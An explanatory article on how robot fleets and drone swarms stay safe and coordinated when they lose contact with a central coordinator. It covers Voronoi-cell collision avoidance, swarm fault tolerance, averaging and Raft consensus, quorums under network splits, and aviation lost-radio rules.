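A robot's Voronoi cell is the part of the floor that is closer to it than to any other robot. If two robots stay in their own cells, their centres cannot cross, but their bodies can still touch at the border. A buffered Voronoi cell prevents this by pulling each border back by the robot's own radius. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, On-line Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Vehicles Using Buffered Voronoi Cells*, turned this idea into a rule for moving robots. Each robot repeats these steps many times a second:

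1. It measures where its neighbours are relative to itself.
2. For each neighbour, it draws the line midway between them, at right angles to the direction of the neighbour.
3. It shifts each line towards itself by its own radius. The lines now enclose its cell.
4. It plans a path towards its goal that stays inside the cell, and drives the first part of it.

Suppose two round robots, each with a radius of 0.5 metres, have their centres 4 metres apart. The midway line is 2 metres from each centre, and each cell stops one radius short of that line, 1.5 metres ahead of the robot's centre. If both centres move to the nearest edges of their cells, they are 1 metre apart and the robots just touch. The robots cannot get closer, because each centre stays inside its own cell.

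Zhou and colleagues proved that the rule prevents collisions between robots that can change speed and direction instantly. They also ran more than 70 trials with five small drones in a motion-capture room, where cameras measure positions very accurately. The trials are therefore weaker evidence about drones that rely on their own sensors.

Real trucks cannot change speed instantly. *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora, 2022) notes that the guarantee fails for robots with limited acceleration and for those that steer with two driven wheels and cannot move sideways. In the example above, a truck driving at 2 m/s needs 2 metres to brake but has only 1.5 metres of cell ahead. If both trucks approached each other at that speed, they would collide.

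One solution is to shrink the cell further by the braking distance, as Arul and Manocha (2021), in *V-RVO*, do. Their simulated robots have the same top speed and maximum acceleration as the trucks in the invented warehouse. For two trucks driving straight at each other, the condition becomes:

speed ≤ √(2 × braking rate × (distance between centres / 2 − radius))

Each truck may drive at up to 2 m/s when the two are 5 metres apart, but only 1 m/s when they are 2 metres apart. If racks hide the trucks from each other until they are 2 metres apart, both therefore have to approach the crossing at 1 m/s or less. At the fallback speed of 0.5 m/s, they have 0.75 seconds to react before they must brake.

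Position errors need a further margin. Zhu and colleagues enlarge the buffer until the estimated chance of a collision falls below a chosen limit.

The guarantee also depends on the other robots following the rule. A stopped robot follows it automatically because it stays inside its own cell, but a truck driving to the end of its reserved route may cross a neighbour's cell. If half the fleet follows stored routes after an outage and the other half stays within Voronoi cells, neither method's guarantee applies. People don't follow the rule either, so the trucks still need their safety scanners.

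### Dividing the swerve

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) works with velocities instead of areas. For each neighbour, a robot calculates which velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, such as the next five seconds. It makes half of the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision and relies on the neighbour to make the other half. Each neighbour rules out some velocities, and the robot chooses the remaining one closest to its preferred velocity.

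Suppose two approaching drones need to move apart sideways at 1 m/s to miss each other, so each moves aside at 0.5 m/s. If one is flying a stored route home and does not react, the other initially makes only half the necessary change. It can swerve more at the next calculation, but this is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

ORCA makes robots swerve earlier than buffered Voronoi cells do, which change a robot's path only when another robot is close. However, ORCA needs the neighbours' velocities as well as their positions. Zhou and colleagues describe it as relying on a communication network for this information, so after a network failure the robots would have to measure velocities with their own sensors.

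ORCA guarantees safety for robots that can change velocity instantly, as long as each can find a velocity that satisfies all its neighbours. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity, so ORCA selects the one that comes closest, and robots can collide. This happened in a simulation with 70 robots by Arul and Manocha. Their method, which combines ORCA's underlying idea with Voronoi cells, avoided collisions in the same scene but took about three times as long to calculate. The method assumes that every robot has its neighbours' exact positions and velocities.

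### Safe but stuck

Neither rule guarantees that a robot will reach its goal. Suppose two robots meet head-on, each with its goal behind the other. Under the Voronoi rule, each robot drives to the edge of its cell and stays there, because no other point in the cell is closer to its goal.

In *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) proved a similar result for control barrier functions, another common method. A robot using this method stays as close to its preferred velocity as it can while keeping a safe distance. If two robots and their goals lie on one line in this head-on arrangement, the robots always stall, even if one drives towards its goal more aggressively. The pull towards the goal exactly cancels the push away from the other robot. In an experiment with three real robots, all three stalled and someone had to free them by hand. The paper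 also cites simulations in which methods from ORCA's family stalled in symmetric encounters.

A small random movement often frees stuck robots, but they may get stuck again. Grover and colleagues developed a procedure, supported by a proof, and demonstrated it on two and three robots. The number of possible standoffs grows very quickly with the number of robots. In Arul and Manocha's method, a stuck robot swaps places with a neighbour while the robots around them hold still. This worked for 16 robots moving from a circle into a square grid, but Arul and Manocha do not guarantee that it always will.

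*LIVEPOINT* (2025) instead changes the robots' speeds when it detects a likely deadlock. According to its analysis, two equally fast robots in a symmetric encounter are sure to get through only if one at least doubles its speed. A truck already at its speed limit cannot speed up, but the other truck could halve its speed.

None of this helps two trucks that meet in an aisle too narrow for passing. One has to reverse, and if ten others are waiting behind it, they have to reverse first. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) notes that systems for resolving deadlock almost always treat the floor as a network and allocate parts of it to robots. A coordinator does this when it reserves routes. Without a coordinator, the simplest way to prevent these deadlocks is to make each narrow aisle one-way and store its direction in every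 truck's map.

### One broken robot can hold back the group

In swarm robotics, group behaviour such as flocking arises without a leader, from each robot's response to its neighbours. Many researchers have described swarms as robust by nature because the group does not depend on any one robot. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined that claim for a swarm that moves to a beacon and surrounds it.

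The robots in this swarm stay together by radio. Each one regularly broadcasts its presence and a list of its neighbours, and turns back if it seems to be leaving the group. Winfield and Nembrini considered how six kinds of fault in one or a few robots affect five group behaviours, such as staying together and moving to the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one.

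All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer move but kept transmitting, because either its motors or its control software had failed. The other robots still treat it as a member and turn back to stay in contact, so it can hold the whole swarm in place. A robot that loses all power is much less harmful because it stops transmitting, and the others drive around it like any other obstacle.

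Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust. But they also gave a simple model in which larger swarms can be less reliable:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here R is the chance that a swarm of N robots works, p₁ is each robot's chance of becoming an anchor, and p₆ is its chance of failing completely. With p₁ at 0.1% and p₆ at 10%, a swarm is most likely to work with three or four robots. With 200 robots, R is about 82%, because the chance that at least one becomes an anchor is 18%. The model is pessimistic because it treats any anchor as a failure of the whole swarm, while in simulations a swarm could sometimes pull free.

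Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured how long pulling free takes, using ten small laboratory robots that move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot avoids others that come too close, and turns towards the centre of the group after 2.5 seconds without having to avoid another robot. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly more distance from others than robots whose view is blocked, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots.

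Researchers disabled robots in a swarm heading for a beacon, with ten runs for each kind of failure, and timed how long the rest took to leave the failed robots behind. This would take 328 seconds if a failure did not slow the group. One completely dead robot raised the average to 387 seconds, and two raised it to 453. One robot with dead motors but working signals raised it to 879 seconds. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs.

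Bjerknes and Winfield then calculated how reliability changes with size. They treated the swarm as working if at least k of its N robots still work after a time t:

P = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where r = e^(−t / MTBF)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N, r is the chance that one robot still works after time t, and MTBF is a robot's mean time before failure. The MTBF is set to 8 hours, based on an earlier study that tracked 13 robots over two years. Based on the paper's experiments, the swarm can tolerate an estimated 10% failed robots, so k is 0.9 × N. The time t is how long the swarm needs to leave a failed robot behind. It grows in proportion to N, at 87.9 seconds per robot, because a larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly.

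Their formula gives these results:

| Robots | Time to leave a failed robot behind | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Chance that it still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 26 | 10 | Under 0.1% |

A bigger swarm has more spare robots, but it also has more failures and takes longer to get away from each one. More reliable robots help a lot. A swarm of 70 robots with a mean time between failures of 24 hours per robot is as reliable as a swarm of 20 with a mean time of 8 hours. The exact figures are uncertain because both the 10% tolerance and the 87.9 seconds come from tests with ten robots.

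The table does not apply to warehouse trucks that carry separate loads. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish this kind of parallel work from teamwork, where the result depends on robots interacting. A broken truck can block an aisle, but trucks elsewhere can still deliver.

Anchoring could affect any fleet whose robots try to stay near each other. Suppose a search drone gets stuck in a tree while its radio still works, and the others have a rule to stay within range of every teammate. They would hover around the tree until their batteries ran low. To prevent this, a drone that detects a fault in its own motors should replace its normal signal with a fault message. Its neighbours should also check whether it is moving, because it may not detect the fault itself.

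Winfield and Nembrini suggest that robots identify and isolate partly failed neighbours, which they compare to an immune response. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise argues for active measures, because adding more robots does not solve the problem. Another approach is to act before a worn part fails, which in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost all cases tested.

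### Drones that form a picture without a leader

Robots can also use messages from their neighbours to divide up work. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (Horaira, 2026) simulates drones that form a picture, as in a light show, without a coordinator or a count of the drones in flight.

Each drone stores the picture as a list of positions, ordered by importance. It claims a position that seems free and broadcasts its table of all the claims it has received. Its neighbours merge this table into their own and pass on the result. A claim gradually fades unless its holder keeps renewing it, so if a drone crashes, its claim fades from every table and another drone can take the position. A separate filter based on buffered Voronoi cells limits every movement.

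Horaira proved four things about this design:

- The claims of a destroyed drone disappear from every table within a fixed time. With the main settings, this takes at most 128 time steps, or about 13 seconds at ten steps a second.
- If two drones claim the same position and receive each other's tables, exactly one of them gives it up, provided no third drone nearby claims it too.
- However many drones survive, filling the most important positions first spreads them well over the picture. The largest gap is at most twice the smallest that this number of drones could achieve.
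- Drones cannot collide as long as each can find a permitted move inside its safety cell.

In the hardest setting, the radio reached only ten drone radii, half the messages were lost, motion errors were three times the normal level, and each drone could see only part of the picture the swarm had to form. A swarm of 34 drones still formed the picture in 95% of 240 runs, and in 99% with a second group of settings. A similar method in which claims to positions never expired succeeded in about 5% of runs, because one wrong claim could block a position permanently.

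Horaira also destroyed half of the swarm without informing the survivors. At normal difficulty, the survivors restored at least 90% of the reduced picture in 96% of runs, taking a median of 186 steps. A simulated central planner with perfect information took 27 steps. When three quarters of the drones disappeared, the success rate fell to 71%.

The drones spend about 79 of the 186 steps waiting for old claims to fade. Faster fading would speed up repairs, but the drones would mistake more radio gaps for failures, as they would with a short heartbeat time-out. With the main settings, a drone's claim loses priority after about 18 steps without renewal. If each message has an independent 50% chance of being lost, a neighbour misses 18 in a row only about once in 260,000 tries. Real losses cluster, so this would happen more often outside the simulation.

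The method also formed the picture in all 24 runs with 300 drones. With the filter, drones overlapped in five of 21,088 runs of all kinds, by less than 1% of a drone's diameter. Four of those overlaps happened in jams among 150 or 300 drones, when some safety cells were empty and the proof no longer applied. Without the filter, drones collided in all 720 runs.

A simpler method with the same expiring claims was at least as reliable after equal tuning and repaired the picture faster, which suggests that the expiring claims and the tuning matter more than the rest of the design. But tuning can also make performance worse. Settings tuned on only two shapes, one of them a heart, and two easier difficulty levels never formed a heart at the hardest level, whereas untuned settings succeeded 63% of the time. A designer who tunes fallback behaviour only on mild outages could make it worse in a severe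 one.

Horaira lists several limits of the simulation. It is two-dimensional, all drones act and communicate at the same time, and each senses its neighbours' positions exactly. It also leaves out wind, batteries and real flight dynamics. Wind matters especially for this use, as the Melbourne accident showed.

### Predicting a missing message

When messages stop, a drone can also estimate what its teammates would have sent. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) trained three simulated drones to map an area together. Each drone normally averages the summaries it receives of its teammates' maps and activities. If it loses contact with both teammates, it predicts this average from its memory of earlier messages and its own current observations. It uses the prediction to decide where to fly but never adds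 it to its map, so a wrong prediction cannot create a false obstacle there.

| Condition | Area covered | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| All links working | 92.40% ± 2.64 | 10.30 ± 12.54 |
| Links fail 30% of the time, with prediction | 90.98% ± 2.92 | 8.70 ± 8.49 |
| Same failures, with a blank message instead of a prediction | 70.30% ± 3.61 | 54.90 ± 26.12 |
| No links at any time | 83.44% ± 4.80 | 31.90 ± 21.85 |

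The ± figures are the spread over ten runs. The first two conditions differ by less than this spread, so prediction made up for nearly all the lost messages. The drones predict a combined message rather than each other's positions, and Karakasis and Saad give no prediction error in metres, so the results don't show how far apart the drones must stay to allow for a wrong prediction.

Coverage also stayed at about 91% when links failed half the time. But a drone predicts only when both of its links fail at once, which happens 9% of the time at a 30% failure rate and 25% of the time at a 50% rate if the failures are independent. With no links, coverage fell and collisions roughly tripled. Prediction can therefore make up for brief link failures, but these results do not support relying on it through a long outage.

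Nearly nine collisions per run would be unacceptable for real drones, and the number was about the same with perfect communication. The method needs a separate collision filter, such as the one Horaira used.

### Jobs that only one robot may do

Local rules work well when a robot can sense everything that matters to its decision, or when duplicated work does little harm. Keeping a safe distance depends only on nearby robots. To spread out, each robot can move away from those it senses. If two drones search the same field, this only wastes time and battery.

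Buffered Voronoi cells cannot prevent two robots on different floors from claiming the same lift, because the robots cannot sense each other through the floor. If they also cannot reach each other by radio, each finds no competing claim and calls the lift. The lift may then stop with one robot inside and the other waiting directly outside the door. Collision avoidance can keep both of them there because each blocks the other's path.

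Even within radio range, claims take time to settle. If half of all messages are lost, as in Horaira's hardest setting, the chance that two robots receive each other's tables in the same step is 25%, and the chance that this still hasn't happened after ten steps is about 6%. Two drones that briefly claim the same place in a picture do little harm, because the filter keeps them apart, but if two robots both claim a lift, one second may be enough for both to start driving in.

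Expiring claims are also risky for jobs that must be done only once. For example, a hospital robot might enter a radio dead zone while carrying a patient's single dose of medicine. If its claim expires there, another robot takes over the job, and the patient may receive two doses.

| Task | If two robots both act | What the fleet needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance | Both move aside, as intended | Local sensing and a shared rule |
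| Spreading out or searching | Some areas get covered twice | Local rules; messages reduce the waste |
| Passing through a narrow two-way aisle | They can block each other | A stored one-way direction or a reserved route |
| Using a lift | They can block the door or each other | A controller at the lift that admits one robot at a time |
| Delivering a single dose | The patient may get it twice | One robot assigned in advance, or a check by staff at delivery |

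The controller at the lift could work like the local coordinator proposed for long aisles, with a sensor to confirm that the car is empty. Assigning one robot in advance also prevents duplication, but the job is left undone if that robot fails. To choose a replacement safely, the robots have to reach an agreement that holds even for robots they cannot contact.

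## Reaching agreement without the centre and handing control back

Robots that cannot reach the coordinator may still have to agree, and engineers call two different ways of doing this "consensus". In averaging consensus, each robot holds a value, such as the coordinates of a proposed meeting point, and the robots adjust their values until they match. In decision consensus, the group picks one leader or one plan. Averaging is simpler, but it cannot settle which of two robots gets to use a lift.

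### Agreeing on a number

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the standard averaging method. In each round, every robot compares its value with those of its neighbours, meaning the robots it can reach directly by radio, and moves part of the way towards them:

xᵢ(k + 1) = xᵢ(k) + ε × Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))

Here xᵢ(k) is robot i's value after k rounds, the sum covers its neighbours j, and ε is the step size. The step size must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has. If two robots with values 0 and 9 used a step size of 1, they would swap values every round and never agree.

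Suppose robots A, B and C want to meet in an aisle. They propose points 0, 3 and 9 metres from its entrance. A and C can each communicate only with B, which has two neighbours, so the step size must be below 1/2. With a step size of 1/3, B shifts its proposal by 1/3 × ((0 − 3) + (9 − 3)) = 1 metre in the first round, from 3 to 4 metres.

| Round | A, B, C with both links working | A, B, C with the link between B and C cut |
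|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 3, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 2, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 1.33, 1.67, 9 |
| 3 | 2.67, 4, 5.33 | 1.44, 1.56, 9 |
| 10 | 3.92, 4, 4.08 | 1.50, 1.50, 9 |

With both links working, the values converge to 4, the average of 0, 3 and 9. Each exchange adds to one robot's value exactly what it takes from the other's, so the total stays at 12. If the second link is cut from the start, A and B settle on 1.5 and C stays at 9. If it fails after the first round, A and B settle on 2.5 and C stays at 7. In both cases A and B agree, and they can't tell from their values that C is missing, so the robots also need a list of who should take part.

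How quickly the robots agree depends on how well connected their network is. Olfati-Saber and colleagues measure this by its "algebraic connectivity", a number calculated from the links that is zero when the network is split. For the three robots in a line it is 1, and the disagreement eventually shrinks by a third in each round. A direct link between A and C would raise it to 3, and all three robots would reach 4 in a single round. For 200 robots in a line it is about 0.00025. With the same step size, halving the disagreement could take about 8,400 rounds, or 14 minutes at ten rounds a second.

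A few long links greatly speed up agreement. In a network of 1,000 members with ten links each, randomly redirecting some links can raise the algebraic connectivity, a measure of how quickly the network can reach agreement, by a factor of more than 1,500. Robot radios have limited range, so in a warehouse fixed relays would have to provide the long links.

Links between moving robots also drop and reconnect. *Exponential convergence of multiagent systems with lack of connection* (Ancona, Bentaibi and Rossi, 2025) proves that the values still converge exponentially under known conditions on how often the robots connect. Convergence is slow if information has to pass over many links.

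### Electing a leader

Two robots that want the same lift cannot average their claims. The group has to choose one of them, and no other group may choose differently. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, present a method for such decisions called Raft, which they designed for servers that must keep identical records. The members elect a leader, and the leader then makes the decisions. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and an election works like this:

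1. The leader sends regular heartbeats, and each member restarts a timer whenever one arrives.
2. If a member's timer runs out, it raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks all the others for their votes.
3. Each member votes only once per term, for the first acceptable candidate that asks.
4. A candidate with votes from a majority of the full membership becomes leader and starts sending heartbeats.
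5. If nobody wins, a timer runs out again and a new term begins.

Raft uses a majority as its quorum, the minimum number of members that must agree before a group may act for the whole. Any two majorities of the same membership share at least one member. That member has only one vote per term, so two candidates cannot both win in the same term.

Each member sets its timer at random, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so one candidate usually collects its votes before the others start. In tests with five servers, elections without this randomness consistently took more than 10 seconds because the votes kept splitting. With 5 milliseconds of randomness, the median time without a leader was 287 milliseconds.

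The leader writes each decision into a log and sends copies to the other members. A decision becomes final, or "committed", once a majority has stored it. Members vote only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as their own, so a new leader always has every committed decision. Rutgers University's *Raft distributed consensus* shows what could happen without a majority rule. Three of five computers fail, and the other two keep making decisions. Those two then fail just as two of the others restart, and no running computer has a record of those decisions.

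In the invented warehouse, robot 17 would enter lift 2 only after the group had committed the decision to let it in. If robot 17 then lost contact, the next leader would still have a record that the lift was taken. But Raft cannot stop a robot from acting on an old decision, so if the leader gave robot 17's delivery to another robot, both might deliver. The assignment therefore needs an expiry time. If the load is a single dose of medicine, someone also has to find that dose before sending another.

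Any time-out can give a false alarm when the network is slow, so the group may start an election while its leader is healthy. In Raft, this can leave the group without a leader for a while but cannot produce conflicting committed decisions.

Small wireless devices take longer than servers to replace a failed leader. In *PoHAR* (2026), groups of two to five pollution sensors running Raft took about 3 to 6 seconds. A robot at full speed covers 6 to 12 metres in that time. The leader used about twice as much power as the other sensors, but the difference was only about a third of a watt, which hardly matters for a truck.

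### Quorums in a split fleet

If all 200 robots vote, the quorum is 101. Robots that are out of contact or switched off still count towards the total.

| Split | Robots able to vote in each group | Group that may act |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 120 and 80 | The group of 120 |
| Two groups, with 30 robots switched off in the larger one | 90 and 80 | None |
| Two equal groups | 100 and 100 | None |
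| Three groups | 90, 70 and 40 | None |

It would be dangerous for a group to lower its quorum because members are missing. If each of the three groups counted only the robots it could reach, each could elect its own leader.

Planned membership changes also need care. Ongaro and Ousterhout give the example of a group that grows from three servers to five. If the servers switch to the new list at different times, two of the original three can elect one leader while three of the new five elect another. Raft therefore requires separate majorities from the old and new lists during a change.

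Having 200 voters also makes elections harder. If 200 timers run out at random over 150 milliseconds, the average gap between them is 0.75 milliseconds. In the server tests, a server took about 15 milliseconds to message all the others and get their replies, so around 20 robots could become candidates before the first had collected its votes. Spreading the timers over 10 seconds would widen the average gap to 50 milliseconds but delay some elections.

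A simpler design is to let five small computers around the building vote on behalf of the whole fleet. Each should have its own power supply, and the system keeps working if any two of the computers fail. After a network split, only the group that can reach three of these computers may act, even if it has 40 robots and the other group has 120. The designer should place the computers so that likely network failures leave three of them connected to the busiest area.

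### Waiting or acting on both sides

When the network splits, a fleet can let both sides make decisions and risk conflict, or make at least one side wait. Gilbert and Lynch discuss the general form of this trade-off in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. While the network is split, a system cannot keep its shared records consistent and also accept every change on both sides.

Raft prioritises consistency. *DiRAC* (2025), a design for robot swarms, does the same and calls consensus fundamental to safe, coordinated action. That is reasonable for shared lifts, but robots can keep a safe distance without consensus, and drones can wait for it only as long as their batteries last.

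In *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype*, Audrito, Basso and colleagues (2026) chose to let both sides act. Their robots guide library users to books. For each request, a robot calculates a score by multiplying its distance from the shelf by the missing share of its battery charge, and the robot with the lowest score takes the job. A robot 4 metres away with a half-full battery scores 2, so it beats one 3 metres away with 20% charge, which scores 2.4. One flaw in the formula is that a fully charged robot scores zero however far away it is.

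In a simulation with five robots, robot 4 drove out of radio range of robots 1, 2 and 3 on its way to a shelf and stayed in contact only with robot 5. Both groups could still start jobs. When the groups reconnected, the software found that robots on both sides were doing the same job and stopped robot 3. In such a conflict, the robot better placed for the job keeps it.

This is a sensible choice for a library, where the worst result is that two robots drive to the same shelf. Audrito and colleagues report that their test cases also worked on physical robots, but the prototype had only two, which communicated through a Wi-Fi router. It therefore provides little evidence of how larger groups, or robots that lose the router, would behave.

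A fleet can also avoid the choice for some resources by dividing them in advance. If a warehouse has ten charging bays, robots in the north hall could have six during a split and robots in the south hall four. Neither group then needs the other's permission to charge, although some bays may stand empty while robots queue for others.

In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots controlled by language models discuss a plan and elect one leader before the task begins. They never hold another election, which avoids rival leaders but leaves no way to replace a leader that fails. Each robot still chooses its own actions, so the team can continue for a while without a leader.

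### Faulty and hostile members

Averaging is easy to disrupt. If one robot never changes its value, all the others converge to that value, as Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out. In the aisle example, if C's software froze at 9, A and B would both end up at 9.

A common defence is W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced), described in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013). Each robot ignores the F highest and F lowest values it receives, where F is the number of faulty neighbours it has to tolerate, and averages the rest with its own value. Suppose a robot with the value 4 receives 3, 4, 5, 5 and 100. With F = 1, it drops 3 and 100, then averages its own 4 with the remaining 4, 5 and 5 to get 4.5. Without the filter, the average would be about 20.

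The filter also discards values from non-faulty robots, so the robots need more links. With F = 1, a robot that has only two neighbours ignores both and never changes its value. A, B and C would therefore stay at 0, 3 and 9 even if none of them were faulty.

Having many neighbours does not guarantee agreement either. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example that fits the invented warehouse. Suppose each hall has 100 robots, and every robot is linked to all the others in its hall and to exactly one in the other hall. The robots in the north hall start with the value 2 and those in the south hall with 6. Each robot has 100 neighbours but receives only one value that differs from its own, which it discards as extreme, so the two halls never agree.

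A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. W-MSR can tolerate up to F faulty neighbours per robot if the network is (2F + 1)-robust, so tolerating one takes a 3-robust network. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked* (2022), 2F-robustness is not always enough.

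*Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) shows that any r-robust network needs at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links. A network of five robots needs at least nine of its ten possible links to be 3-robust. The most robust network of 200 robots can tolerate 49 faulty neighbours per robot, but it needs at least 14,850 of the 19,900 possible links. Tolerating one faulty neighbour per robot takes far fewer links, but each robot still needs at least three neighbours, and the links have to be in the right places.

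*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) notes that large robot teams may not have such dense networks. The robots also have to agree on F beforehand, and a wrong estimate can prevent agreement. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking a network's exact robustness is computationally hard, so a large moving fleet can't rely on doing it continuously. A quicker test uses the network's algebraic connectivity, because robustness is always at least half that value, rounded up. In a sparse network, though, this guaranteed minimum may be too low to be useful.

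*Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) describes a method for sparse networks that gets some of the healthy followers to agree when standard methods fail. The fleet then needs a rule for the healthy followers that don't reach agreement, such as stopping.

The proof behind W-MSR has needed repairs. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked it by computer and found several missing steps and imprecise wording in the main theorem. Even with a correct proof, W-MSR only keeps the final value within the range of the healthy robots' starting values, so a faulty robot can still push it towards one end.

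Raft has no such filter, because it assumes that faulty members stop rather than send false messages. With five voters, a single hacked computer could vote for two candidates in the same term. If the other four votes were split evenly, both candidates would reach the quorum of three. Other protocols can tolerate voters that send false messages, but they need more voters and more messages.

### When the coordinator comes back

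Suppose the coordinator's server restarts after ten minutes. By then, the robots have elected their own leader, moved and completed tasks. The coordinator's records are out of date, and some of its old orders may still be in transit to the robots.

Term numbers let robots reject those orders. If the coordinator was working in term 7 and the group has since elected a leader for term 8, a robot that has recorded term 8 rejects any order marked 7. In Raft, the rejected leader gets the newer number in the reply and steps down. Each robot has to save the number to storage that survives a reboot, or it might accept old orders after restarting.

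A robot that lost contact with the group may not have received notice of term 8, so it would still accept an order from term 7. The coordinator must therefore also stop issuing orders when it cannot reach a quorum.

The two sides then have to merge their records. Raft does this by deleting uncommitted entries that conflict with the leader's log. That is fine for a decision that no robot has acted on, but deleting the record of a delivery does not undo the delivery. A fleet should therefore keep a separate record of what its robots physically did and never delete from it. If every task has a unique number, the coordinator can compare the records task by task.

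| One group's record | The other group's record | What the coordinator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Not started | Mark the task as finished |
| Finished | In progress | Stop the second robot and have it return its load |
| In progress | In progress | Let one robot continue and have the other return its load |
| Finished | Finished | Keep both records, correct the stock count and have staff find the extra item |
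| Assigned to a robot that is still silent | Not started | Keep the task reserved until someone has checked on the robot |

The recorded times are not enough to show which robot acted first, because the robots' clocks may have drifted apart during the outage.

The coordinator needs the robots' actual positions before it releases any routes. Staff may have pushed some robots aside while they were powered off, so each robot should check its position against its surroundings before reporting it. If a robot does not report, its last known routes have to stay closed. The coordinator should then release the other robots in small batches, because restarting them all at once can cause a traffic surge.

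A restored connection doesn't show that all this has happened, so the fleet needs a rule for who may declare normal operation. When Raft changes a group's membership, a leader that is not on the new list steps down only after the group has committed the change, so the old and new groups can never decide independently. A fleet's temporary leader could similarly record that the coordinator takes over in term 9. Once a quorum has stored this entry, the temporary leader stops giving orders and the coordinator starts.

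If no group has a quorum, as in the 90/70/40 split, none can commit the handover, so someone on site has to confirm that all three groups have stopped and authorise the restart. The restart command needs a higher term number than any leader has used, so robots reject older orders. A person should also authorise the restart after any emergency stop, because the records may not show whether someone is still among the robots.

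### Giving authority to whoever has the better picture

Even when the central coordinator is working, a robot can have better information about its immediate surroundings. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes assigning authority separately for each encounter between a vehicle and a piece of equipment, such as a conveyor. The choice depends on how current and consistent the coordinator's information is and on how much the equipment reports about its own state.

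| Coordinator's information | Equipment that reports its state in detail | Equipment that reports little |
|---|---|---|
| Current and consistent | The vehicle follows the coordinator | The vehicle decides during the final approach, then reports back |
| Old or contradictory | The vehicle relies on its own sensors and raises an alert | The vehicle stops, raises an alert and waits for clearance |

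Authority can pass to the vehicle when it comes within a set distance of the equipment, when its sensors contradict the coordinator's information, or when that information is too old. Authority returns to the coordinator when the job is finished or the vehicle detects a deadlock. The receiver has to acknowledge each transfer.

Markaj and colleagues tested this in one simulated scenario, with two vehicles heading for the same transfer point. The coordinator's data showed the point as ready, but the point was still moving into position. Under fixed central control, both vehicles relied on this outdated information and deadlocked after 12 seconds. With the new method, the vehicle in front took over after 7 seconds as it came close, and its sensors showed that the point was not ready. The coordinator then held the other vehicle back, and both completed their transfers. The scenario gave the same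 result with VDA 5050 messages.

This shows that the method can work, but not how often it would help or whether it would cause new problems. Markaj and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and assumed that the program assigning authority never fails. They say the main open problem is how to choose the thresholds.

The successful run also depended on a working connection, because the coordinator had to correct its information and hold back the other vehicle. The method would therefore be more useful just after an outage, when the connection is back but the coordinator's map is out of date. Even then, an acknowledgement can get lost, leaving the vehicle in charge while the coordinator has no record of it. So the coordinator should keep other vehicles away from the transfer point from when it offers authority until it receives a report that the point is clear.

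## Military rules for lost communications

Armed forces expect to lose contact at some point, so they decide beforehand what people and machines may do without it. Some rules prescribe an exact action so that everyone else can predict it, while others give a purpose and let whoever is there decide how to act. A harder question is whether an armed drone that has lost contact may attack something nobody has approved as a target.

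### Radio failure in crewed flight

A pilot flying in cloud depends on air traffic controllers to keep other aircraft away. The US rule 14 CFR 91.185 sets out what the pilot must do if the radio fails. If the weather is clear enough to fly by sight, the pilot continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the rule gives this order for choosing a route:

1. The route in the last clearance from air traffic control.
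2. If a controller was steering the aircraft by headings, a direct line to the point, route or airway named in that instruction.
3. Without an assigned route, the route the controller said to expect.
4. Without that either, the route in the flight plan.

For altitude, the pilot takes the highest of three values: the last one assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for that stretch of the route. Suppose a controller has assigned 6,000 feet and told the pilot to expect 8,000. The minimum is 10,000 feet over a mountain ridge and 5,000 elsewhere. The pilot flies at 8,000 feet, climbs to 10,000 for the ridge and then returns to 8,000. The rule also sets when the pilot may start the approach, based on a time from the controller or the arrival time in the flight plan.

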